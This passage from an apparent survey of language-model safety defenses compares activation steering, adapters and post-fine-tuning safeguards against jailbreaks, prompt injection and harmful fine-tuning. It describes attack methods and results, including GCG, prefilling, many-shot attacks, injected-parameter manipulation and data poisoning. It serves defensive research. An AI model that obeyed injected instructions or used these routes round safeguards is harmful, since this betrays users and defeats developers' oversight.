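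Chen and colleagues also exclude malicious users from their claims. SecPO relies on knowing which text is untrusted and on having a clean version of each input to imitate. A jailbreak has no separate section of untrusted text, and removing the harmful part of the request may leave nothing to answer. A similar method could work if developers chose a refusal as the target, but these results do not show how robust the resulting adapter would be.

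### Budgets, access and less skilled attackers

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should also measure how much effort an attack takes. Security engineers judge a lock or a cipher partly by how much work it takes to break, and a defense succeeds if breaking it takes more effort than the attack is worth.

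They allowed ten attempts per request and measured the computation needed for half of the requests to succeed. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request, and ready-made jailbreak templates needed 23 trillion. Going from the 0.5-billion-parameter version to the 7B version increased the computation twentyfold for GCG but less than threefold for the templates. Making only GCG harder does little to stop an attacker who can use templates instead.

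Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and more vulnerable to another. In one study, safety training with reinforcement learning lowered PAIR's success rate against Qwen3 4B from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The study did not include safety adapters, but its results are a reason to test an adapter with several attacks that require different amounts of compute.

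In absolute terms, the attacks still take little time and money. The GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. The search attack needed a median of 14 attempts to break the undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 37 to break Meta SecAlign, so that adapter slowed the attacker a little. SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack on Qwen3.6 27B from $5.92 to $34.90, although the second figure rests on only seven successes. Paying $35 per success might deter a spammer who has to tailor an injection to each of thousands of victims, but it would hardly deter someone who needs one set of dangerous instructions.

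Attackers in these studies also had more information than many real attackers have. The reinforcement-learning attack on circuit breakers used an attacking model without safety training and the probabilities the target model assigned to particular words, which chat services usually hide. The search attacks on AgentDojo received feedback after each attempt, including a confidence score when the defense was a detector. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may never learn what the victim's assistant did with it, and a provider might notice a customer who makes hundreds of failed attempts. Strong attack tools depend on language models that will write attacks. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help, while several open-weight Chinese models did not refuse.

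These limits matter less if the provider uses a public model and a public adapter, because the attacker can then practice on a private copy.

A defense that fails adaptive tests may still be useful against people who only try jailbreaks they find online. Nasr and colleagues, for example, consider detectors a limited but practical way to stop opportunistic attacks. The case for adapters is similar, since circuit breakers cut the average success rate of standard attacks on Llama 3 8B tenfold and Meta SecAlign stopped most of AgentDojo's fixed injections. This benefit may not last, because once a skilled attacker publishes a jailbreak that works on the defended model, unskilled users can copy it. The protection then depends on how quickly the developer can learn of the jailbreak and train a replacement adapter.

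## Activation steering as a defense

A steering defense is often faster to build than an adapter, because many steering vectors need no gradient descent. The developer can also change the vector's strength or switch it off at any time. An attacker can't simply tell the model to ignore the vector, as they might with a written safety instruction, because the vector is not part of the text. But the attacker's text still determines the activations to which the vector is added, so a jailbreak could succeed by changing those activations.

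### Finding and applying a vector

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, use the most common recipe. They split a collection of harmful requests into those that the model refuses, *R*, and those that it answers, *C*. At each layer they record the activation *h*(*x*) at the last token of each request and subtract one average from the other:

$$v=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}h(x)-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}h(x).$$

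Because both sets contain harmful requests, the difference should mostly reflect refusal and not the subject of the request. When the model runs, its code replaces each activation *h* with

$$h'=h+\lambda v,$$

where λ is the strength. A positive λ pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one pushes it away.

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) compute the steering vector from 10,000 contrasting pairs, which they make by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer. They center the resulting activations and take the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most.

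A developer can also train the vector while the rest of the model stays frozen. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, do this with reference-free preference steering (RePS). For a request *x*, let *y*₊ be an answer with the desired trait and *y* an ordinary answer. When the vector is added, RePS minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_+|}\log p_v(y_+\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y\mid x)\Big),$$

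where *p*ᵥ is the steered model's probability, |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer, and β is larger when the original model finds the desired answer unlikely. Wu and colleagues leave out DPO's comparison with a frozen copy because steering often aims at answers that the original model would almost never give. A second term trains the same vector to suppress the trait when its direction is removed from the activations.

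Developers choose the layer and the strength by trial and error. If the strength, λ, is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Lee and colleagues searched by hand for the layers and strength to use with their refusal vector. For each method and training objective, Wu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings on their smaller models and 168 on their larger ones.

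### Why one strength does not suit every request

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. The model refuses whenever the first number is above 0, and the second is higher for more harmful requests. The steering vector is *v* = (1, 0), so steering adds λ to the first number. The values below are invented.

| Request | Activation | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (3, 5) | refuses | refuses | refuses |
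| Disguised harmful request | (−5, 2) | answers | answers | refuses |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | (−2, −3) | answers | answers | refuses |
| Bread recipe | (−8, −6) | answers | answers | answers |

A strength of 1 is too weak for the disguised request, which moves only from −5 to −4. A strength of 6 moves it to 1, so the model refuses it, but also moves the harmless question about the frozen program from −2 to 4, so the model refuses that too. No fixed strength makes the model refuse the disguised request and still answer the harmless question, because the disguised request starts further from refusal.

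Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in three real models. The amount of steering needed to make a model refuse increased almost linearly with how far the jailbreak had moved the activation away from refusal. Some harmless requests also had activations on the side away from refusal, and these looked much like the activations of jailbreaks.

### Conditional and adaptive steering

The second number in the example offers a way out, since it separates the disguised request from the harmless question. Conditional activation steering (CAST), the method of Lee and colleagues, uses this kind of information as a switch. It computes a condition vector *c* from harmful and harmless prompts and compares each new activation with it:

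$$h'=h+f\big(\text{sim}(h,\text{proj}_c h)\big)\cdot\lambda v.$$

Here proj_*c* *h* is the part of *h* along *c*, sim is the cosine similarity, and *f* is 1 if the similarity is on the harmful side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and which side of it counts as harmful. In the example, a rule that adds 6*v* only when the second number is positive would handle all four requests correctly.

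Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. On the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% for harmless ones. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. These tests did not include jailbreaks.

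AdaSteer replaces the switch with a continuously varying strength. It measures how far a request lies along the refusal direction and along a second direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests among those the model answered. Two fitted lines turn these positions into a push towards refusal and an opposing push towards compliance. In the example, a request with activation (*a*, *b*) might receive a total push of 1 − *a* + 2*b*. The disguised request would end at 5 and the question about the frozen program at −5, so the model would refuse the first and answer the second.

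Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on seven kinds of jailbreak. They also measured how often the models answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, CAST | ASR, AdaSteer | Harmless answered, no defense | Harmless answered, CAST | Harmless answered, AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 36.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 97.9% |
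| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% | 58.0% | 8.3% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7% | 65.9% | 14.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |

CAST hardly helped on two of the three models. It stopped none of the attacks that encode the request in a cipher, probably because a condition vector computed from plain requests doesn't detect encoded ones. AdaSteer stopped 75% to 88% of these cipher attacks. However, its developers adjusted the fitted lines on a small set of jailbreaks. These jailbreaks did not overlap with the test prompts, but if they were of the same types, the results overstate how well AdaSteer would handle new types.

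Steering whose strength depends on the input can also resist some adaptive attacks. *AlphaSteer* (2025) computes the steering vector from the activation and is designed to leave harmless requests almost unchanged. GCG attacks that took the defense into account succeeded 42.5% of the time on the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, 20.5% with a fixed refusal vector and 4.5% with AlphaSteer. GCG ran for only 200 steps instead of the usual 500.

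*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested AlphaSteer on a Mistral and a Llama model. AlphaSteer stopped nearly all attacks of four kinds, but about half of the prefilling attacks succeeded. Prefilling attacks supply the start of the model's answer, and the activations can then look harmless when the defense reads them. The same weakness would affect any defense that bases its steering only on the prompt's activations.

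### Is a steering defense just a small adapter?

*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2026) treats steering vectors as ordinary adapters. It shows that one kind of steering, whose strength depends on a linear classifier, can be written as a rank-1 LoRA update plus a fixed vector. If steering defenses in general are adapters, they should be no more robust than the best possible adapter.

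The mathematics largely supports the comparison. Many layers compute *Wh* + *b*, where *b* is a fixed vector called the bias. As *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, adding a steering vector to the result is the same as changing the bias:

$$(Wh+b)+\lambda v=Wh+(b+\lambda v).$$

Adding a fixed steering vector to a model's activations is equivalent to changing a bias at the same point in the network, so training that can change that bias could reproduce the vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) likewise describes steering as a rank-1 LoRA update restricted to a single direction.

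AdaSteer is more complicated but has nearly the same form. Its push towards compliance lies along the same line as its push towards refusal, so the second direction affects only the amount. Since both amounts are linear in the activation, the whole defense reduces to

$$h'=h+(a\cdot h+c)\,d,$$

where *d* is the refusal direction, *a* is a fixed vector and *c* is a constant. This is a rank-1 LoRA update plus a change of bias, except that AdaSteer sets the amount once for each prompt and LoRA would compute it separately for each token.

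Some steering defenses do not fit this description. CAST has a threshold, which a linear update cannot reproduce, and a developer can steer only some parts of the input, whereas a merged adapter acts on all of it. The argument also assumes an adapter with ideal settings, which training may not find. It is a good reason not to expect extra robustness from steering as such, but it is not enough to predict which method will do better in a particular test.

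How well steering works also depends on how the developer finds the vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a trained vector can produce behaviors that vectors computed from activation differences do not, even when both are applied at the same place in the model. Poor results from a difference-based vector are therefore weak evidence against steering in general.

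### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that most studies compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and that few compare them with fine-tuning or PEFT. In the matched-size comparison by Alfarra and colleagues, steering did worse than both soft prompts and LoRA.

The steering benchmark AxBench tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its answers. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the final score is their harmonic mean. The table shows Wu and colleagues' results for written prompts, for vectors and LoRA adapters trained with RePS, and for simple differences of means. Where they tested two layers, it shows the results for the earlier one.

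| Model | Written prompt | Trained vector | LoRA | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.297 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 | not tested |

The trained vector beat LoRA on the three larger models, although LoRA's rank-4 adapters had more parameters and acted on four layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that a wider search of training settings might have improved LoRA's results. Written prompts did best on those three models. They were also better at keeping a concept out of answers, unless the user told the model to ignore its instructions.

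Activation steering resisted adversarial users better than written instructions did in tests by Wu and colleagues. They used 20 rules that a developer might set for a model's answers, and the user's prompt asked the model to disregard them. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the trained vector scored 0.870, compared with 0.427 for a written instruction placed before the user's text and 0.171 for one placed after it. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.734, 0.275 and 0.135. Larger models follow instructions better, apparently including instructions to ignore earlier ones.

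The advantage is less consistent than Wu and colleagues suggest. On the two smaller models, the vector applied at the later of two layers did worse than the instruction placed first. They also tested many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of the model misbehaving. Against this attack on the 12B model, the vector clearly beat an instruction placed first but only matched one placed after the user's text. The attacks against which steering did better were also aimed at written instructions, which the steered model did not have. An attacker who knew about the vector might do better. The rules concerned matters such as format rather than safety, and the attack tests did not include LoRA.

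In safety tests, fine-tuning has usually done better than steering. *When Do Model Internals Help* (2026) compares several steering methods with DPO, a fine-tuning method. Under AIM, a well-known role-playing jailbreak, the attack success rate was 2.7% after DPO and 30.8% with Flow, the best of the steering methods. Two simpler steering methods gave little control. DPO also improved steadily with more training data, while steering depended more on the data's quality. Flow could compete with DPO when there were only a few good examples.

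Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tried steering and full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. Their steering vectors were meant to help the model distinguish its own words from a user's imitation of them, rather than to represent refusal. They tried three such vectors at many layers and strengths, but the steering was either too weak to stop the jailbreaks or strong enough to disrupt the model's normal use of examples as well.

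Ackerman and Panickssery suspected that the model treated an unfamiliar vector as noise, so they also added vectors during fine-tuning to let the model adjust to them. In some runs they trained the vector itself. None of these versions reliably beat fine-tuning alone. With the longest attacks, fine-tuning alone raised the share of acceptable answers from 56% to 98% on one set of harmful questions, and from 4% to 100% on prompts meant to make the model insult the user. It also made refusals of harmless requests less common. They give no figures for steering, and a refusal vector might have done better, but this was a serious attempt at a task for which steering seemed well suited.

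### CounterSteer

The most extensive tests of a steering defense appeared in September 2026 and concern prompt injection. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) looks for a direction in the activations that makes a model treat text in a document or email as an instruction. He computes it as the difference between the model's mean activations when it follows an injected instruction and when it resists one. He then checks that subtracting the direction makes the model follow fewer injections and adding it makes the model follow more.

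Many candidate directions failed this check. One separated attacks very clearly, but steering along it left the attack success rate unchanged at about 30%, so a direction can reveal a model's decision without controlling it.

CounterSteer subtracts the chosen direction *d* from the activation of every token in a tool's output:

$$h'=\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h-\alpha\sigma d}{\lVert h-\alpha\sigma d\rVert}.$$

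Here σ measures how much the activations normally vary along *d*, and α is the steering strength. The rest of the formula restores the activation's original length, so only its direction changes. The defense is always on, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool. The only information it requires is which text came from a tool.

Russinovich tested five open-weight models on 180 AgentDojo cases. The last column compares the harmless tasks completed with and without the defense.

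| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, CounterSteer | Usefulness retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

In all the attacks that still worked on gpt-oss-20b, the user had told the model to follow instructions in a document. CounterSteer isn't designed to prevent these attacks, since following the document is arguably what the user asked for.

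The next table compares defenses on gpt-oss-20b, using a separate set of runs. AutoDojo is an adaptive attack that rewrites each injection up to six times based on the defended model's behavior. CachePrune removes parts of the model's stored computation for untrusted text, and AGRI adds a warning to the model's reasoning when a detector finds signs of an injection.

| Defense | Fixed injections, ASR | AutoDojo, ASR | Usefulness retained |
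|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 67.3% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 17.5% | 90.6% |
| SecAlign | see below | 16.0% | 90.4% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 14.3% | 78.0% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 30.5% | 88.7% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 16.6% | 58.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 20.5% | 52.7% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 31.6% | 48.9% | 88.2% |

CounterSteer offers one of the best compromises between safety and usefulness. SecAlign, which Russinovich trained as an adapter for this model, comes closest to it. In a separate test with a shorter output limit, 9 of 180 fixed injections succeeded against SecAlign and 12 against CounterSteer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steering and a trained adapter performed about equally well here, which fits the argument that they are closely related.

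Besides AutoDojo, the adaptive evaluation included a GCG attacker that had the exact steering vector and strength. It still succeeded in only two of 52 cases, so the defense does not depend on secrecy. Russinovich also replayed injections that had worked for human attackers in a public contest. None of the 2,052 attempts succeeded against the defense, but only 128 had succeeded without it, because the contestants had written their attacks for other models.

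AutoDojo's success rate on Qwen3 30B fell from 73.0% to 18.8%, a drop similar to the one on gpt-oss-20b. On Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%, and Gemma and GLM weren't tested against adaptive attacks. The budget of six rewrites was also small compared with the 800 attempts per case in the SecPO study, and no human attacked CounterSteer directly. These results are better than those of most earlier defenses, but they don't rule out a failure like Meta SecAlign's.

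The steering defense remained weak against parameter manipulation, in which the model uses the right tool but takes a detail from the attacker, such as the account number for a payment. It was better at stopping hijacks, in which the injection makes the model use a tool that the user never asked for. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each kind of attack on 18 cases. At least one wording succeeded in three cases for hijacks and in 13 for parameter manipulation. SecAlign allowed only one of the 18 manipulations, but its training had included the same kinds of wording.

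Russinovich traced this weakness to the point where the model makes its decision. He trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations whether a manipulation would succeed. The classifiers scored 0.53 on the injected text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and between 0.82 and 0.90 at the point where the model wrote the manipulated value. The model seems to adopt the attacker's value during its own reasoning, after the steered text has ended. Steering the reasoning as well did not help significantly.

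The steered text also becomes somewhat harder for the model to use. When Russinovich placed test questions inside it, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on school mathematics did not fall, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points and its score for following instructions fell by 15.2. Random vectors of the same size reduced usefulness on AgentDojo even more, so disturbing the activations in any direction may cause much of the loss.

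CounterSteer leaves the user's own text unchanged, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks.

### Vectors that weaken safety by accident

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such steering vectors on three open-weight models. A compliance vector, computed from harmless instructions, was meant to reduce needless refusals. A formatting vector was meant to make the model answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read.

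Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the model's share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. But both also made models less safe. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B on plain HarmBench requests from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, though unrelated to refusal, raised the rate against Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%.

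Jailbreaks became more effective too. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with three automated attacks that rewrite the request using the model's replies. The attackers could not see or change the vectors.

| Attack | Requests | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 88.75% | 95% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |

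The CoP results are the most reliable. With only 50 requests, the JSON vector's effect on PAIR is two extra successes, which could be due to chance.

A simple calculation shows how a harmless vector could have this effect. Suppose that a model refuses when a score *w*·*h* is high enough, where *w* is a fixed direction. Steering changes the score to

$$w\cdot(h+\lambda v)=w\cdot h+\lambda\,(w\cdot v).$$

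If the steering vector *v* points even slightly against the refusal direction *w*, steering moves every request away from refusal by the same amount. The model then answers requests it would have narrowly refused, and a jailbreak needs a smaller shift to get the others answered. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most at the start of the answer, where models usually begin either to refuse or to comply.

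In a preliminary experiment, computing the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts reduced the damage to safety and kept the benefit for harmless requests. The paper also recommends repeating safety tests whenever a developer changes a vector, its layer or its strength. The same precaution makes sense for a model with a refusal adapter or soft prompt, because adding a formatting vector later could weaken a safeguard that had passed its tests without the vector.

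## Safeguards after further fine-tuning

Many organizations fine-tune a model on their own documents or for a particular task before they use it. This can weaken the model's refusals even if nobody intends it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and others found that full fine-tuning on harmless data made chat models less safe, and that some PEFT methods could reduce safety even more. A safeguard may therefore pass its tests at release but be much weaker by the time customers use the model.

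How a safeguard can be preserved or restored depends on who runs the training. A company that customizes a model with harmless data wants to keep the safeguard and can test for damage. A customer who sends harmful examples to a provider's fine-tuning service may want to remove the safeguard, but the provider runs the training and can constrain or repair the result. If an attacker has the weights, nobody else can intervene, so the developer has to build any protection into the weights before release.

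### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new examples, and nothing in that loss rewards the model for continuing to refuse. Refusals suffer if the weight changes that help with the new task also happen to affect them. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, looked for this kind of interference in Llama 3 8B. They trained a LoRA adapter for safety, treated its weights in each layer as a safety direction *v*, and calculated

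$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient from training example *i*, signed so that a negative score means a step away from safety. In the first half of the model's layers, the score was negative for harmful answers, as one would expect, but also for school mathematics problems. The team chose these layers because the contrast was clearest there, so the result shows that interference occurs but not how large it is across the whole model.

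Freezing the weights most relevant to safety only partly protects a model during further fine-tuning. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested this on a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. After ordinary fine-tuning, direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 53.8% of the time on average. Freezing the 10% of weights most relevant to safety lowered the rate to 34.0%, and freezing half of all the weights lowered it to 18.4%. Safety seems to depend a little on very many weights, so training can weaken it by changing those that aren't frozen. This is consistent with the work of Ponkshe and colleagues, who looked for a separate safety subspace and didn't find one.

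### Harmless customization with different PEFT methods

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of PEFT methods. The study fine-tuned chat models from four families (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) on cleaned collections of ordinary conversations, none of which were meant to teach refusal. It therefore measures how harmless tuning affects a model's existing safety, and does not test whether a safety adapter survives later training.

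The team used LoRA, prompt tuning, a variant of prompt tuning called P-tuning, and IA³, which learns vectors that scale some of the numbers inside each layer. They discarded 29 models that crashed or could no longer hold a sensible conversation, leaving 235. Each of these responded to 330 plain harmful requests.

On average, the share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Models tuned with LoRA or IA³ mostly stayed about as safe or became slightly safer, while those tuned with prompt tuning or P-tuning more often became less safe. P-tuning reduced safety in all 11 categories of harm and prompt tuning in seven. P-tuning's results also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points compared with 3.1 for IA³.

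The effect also depended on the model. Llama and Gemma started out almost equally safe, but Gemma became significantly less safe while Llama hardly changed. When the team trained another 96 variants on programming examples, safety fell significantly overall, and soft prompts again reduced it the most.

Taraghi and colleagues suggest that soft prompts may bypass existing safeguards because they alter the input directly. Experiments by Alfarra and colleagues support this, since even untrained random vectors made a small model less safe. Another possibility is that the adapters changed the models less than the soft prompts did. Taraghi and colleagues used the same learning rates for all four methods, and a rate that suits a soft prompt may leave a small adapter undertrained.

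Whether a customized model counts as less safe can also depend on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then less common again. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one list of harmful requests and less safe on another.

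Some of the apparent damage came from classification errors. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer multiple-choice science questions seemed to give harmful answers to 48.7% of harmful requests, up from 27.0%. Many of these answers were single letters that Llama Guard had wrongly marked as unsafe.

The amount of training and the training objective may matter too. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained LoRA adapters with six objectives and then tried five known jailbreaks. The attack success rates were similar for all six objectives after little training, but with more training they rose fastest for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, had the lowest rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, it ended with an attack success rate of 8.7% and a mathematics score of 60.0%. Inoculation prompting explicitly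 asks for bad behavior in some training prompts so that the model does not learn to produce it unprompted. It ended with an attack success rate of 9.3% and a mathematics score of 73.5%.

The evidence that the objective is a main cause is weaker than the paper suggests. The team's training data for ORPO paired safe and unsafe answers, so it included safety training that plain supervised fine-tuning lacked. Averaged over all amounts of training, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics had an ASR of 8.5%, the second lowest of the six objectives. On the other three subjects, the objectives differed by less than the margins of error.

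### Harmful examples in a provider's service

A customer who wants to remove a safeguard needs only a small share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. In experiments by Ham and colleagues, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 33.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless mathematics problems. When a tenth of the examples were harmful, the figure was 75.2%. Accuracy in mathematics was only slightly lower, at 69.0% compared with 70.6%, so a provider who checked only the customer's task would see little difference.

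Attackers can also poison training data to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger, or to make the model worse in general, which is called untargeted poisoning. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning under both attacks. Its theoretical analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a model's output as a linear function of small weight changes. In both the analysis and the experiments, LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but untargeted poisoning less well.

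The paper relates this to LoRA's low rank and finds that the rank and the starting values of the matrix *A* affect robustness. Both attacks differ from teaching a model to comply with harmful requests, so these results do not settle whether LoRA makes a fine-tuning service safer.

### Projecting the update: Safe LoRA and CSULoRA

A provider can let the customer's training run as usual and then correct the finished adapter. Safe LoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and others introduced in 2024, compares the chat model with the base model from which its developer made it. For each weight matrix, the difference is

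$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{base}}.$$

Safe LoRA treats the directions in *V* as a safety subspace. Let *P* be the matrix that projects an update onto this subspace. The corrected update is

$$\Delta W'=\begin{cases}P\,\Delta W & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(P\,\Delta W,\Delta W)<\tau,\\ \Delta W & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where sim measures how similar the projected update is to the original one and τ is a threshold. If the update already lies mostly in the subspace, Safe LoRA leaves it alone. The method needs no training and no safety data, but it does need the weights of the base model. The subspace is also only roughly about safety, because *V* contains everything the model learned between the two versions, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

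The results in the table vary a good deal. They include tests from *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The first four rows are for training data that was 5% or 10% harmful, and the last two are for harmless data. The task score is accuracy, except in the CSULoRA tests, where it measures how well the model follows instructions.

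| Test | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, three tasks (GuardSpace study) | 40.5% | 17.6% | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics (Ham and colleagues) | 75.2% | 26.6% | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions (CSULoRA study) | 60.6% | 62.1% | 83.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instructions (CSULoRA study) | 48.9% | 4.0% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
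| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics (Vishnubhotla and colleagues) | 6.9% | 3.2% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, science (Vishnubhotla and colleagues) | 5.7% | 9.7% | 77.7% | 75.9% |

Safe LoRA worked very well on Gemma 3 and not at all on Llama 3.2, with the same data and threshold. The threshold may be one reason. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that a lower value, which others had used, triggered the projection in very few places and made almost no difference. For the last two rows, Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the most accurate version of each model. Picking the safest version of Llama 3.1 8B instead lowered harmful answers to 2.5%, but mathematics accuracy fell to 49.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues were the only team in the table without a competing method of their own.

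CSULoRA replaces the all-or-nothing projection with a gradual one. It splits each update into four parts, according to whether the inputs to which the update responds and the outputs it produces lie in the safety subspace. It keeps the part that lies inside on both sides and multiplies every other part *b* by

$$\gamma_b=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_b},\qquad \lambda_b=\frac{E_b}{E_{\text{in}}+0.05\,E_{\text{total}}},$$

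where *E* is the squared size of a part, *E*ᵢₙ is that of the part CSULoRA keeps and *E*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the sum over all four. Suppose that 20% of the total lies inside on both sides, 60% outside on both sides and 10% in each of the mixed parts. The denominator is then 0.25. The outside part has λ = 2.4 and shrinks to 29% of its size, while the mixed parts have λ = 0.4 and keep 71%. An update that lies mostly outside the subspace therefore shrinks the most, but CSULoRA never removes any part completely.

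The training data contained 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, CSULoRA cut the attack success rate from 60.58% to 1.73%, but the instruction-following score also fell, from 82.96% to 79.20%. The score had been 73.57% before any fine-tuning, so the model kept about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning. On Gemma 3 4B, the attack success rate fell from 48.85% to 1.35%, and the instruction-following score rose slightly, from 84.42% to 85.78%.

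Both attack success rates are lower than those of the original models, which is impressive for a correction that requires no training. But the test used plain harmful requests, so jailbreaks might reveal damage that it missed. A program identified refusals by looking for common phrases, and the team ran each training only once.

### Constraining the training itself

GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, restricts the customer's adapter from the start. It runs several hundred harmful prompts through the original model and collects the activations that enter each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix *X*. It then finds the null space, the directions that none of these activations use, and places a projector *P* onto those directions in front of the adapter. Since *PX* = 0,

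$$(W'+BAP)X=W'X,$$

where *W*′ is the frozen part of the weights. Whatever *A* and *B* learn, the model processes the collected prompts exactly as before. GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for these prompts.

On Llama 2 7B, with a tenth of the training data harmful, GuardSpace reduced the average share of harmful answers from 40.5% to 2.4%, the same share as before fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the three tasks was 69.8%, compared with 67.5% for ordinary LoRA. On Gemma 2 9B, GuardSpace reduced harmful answers in the mathematics test from 50.0% to 2.8%, but its accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 77.0% for Safe LoRA. Most of the reduction in harmful answers comes from the projector. In the mathematics test on Llama 2, 52.0% of answers were harmful without the projector, 5.2% with the projector alone, and 3.6% with both the projector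 and the special starting values.

The equation protects only prompts whose activations resemble those in *X*. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were still harmful, while a little over 200 prompts reduced this to 4–6%. The guarantee may also be only approximate in practice. A few hundred prompts can contain more tokens than there are dimensions in a 7-billion-parameter model's activations, so the tokens may use every direction at least slightly. The projector would then have to treat rarely used directions as unused. An unfamiliar jailbreak could produce activations outside the protected set, and the team did not test any jailbreaks in its main experiments.

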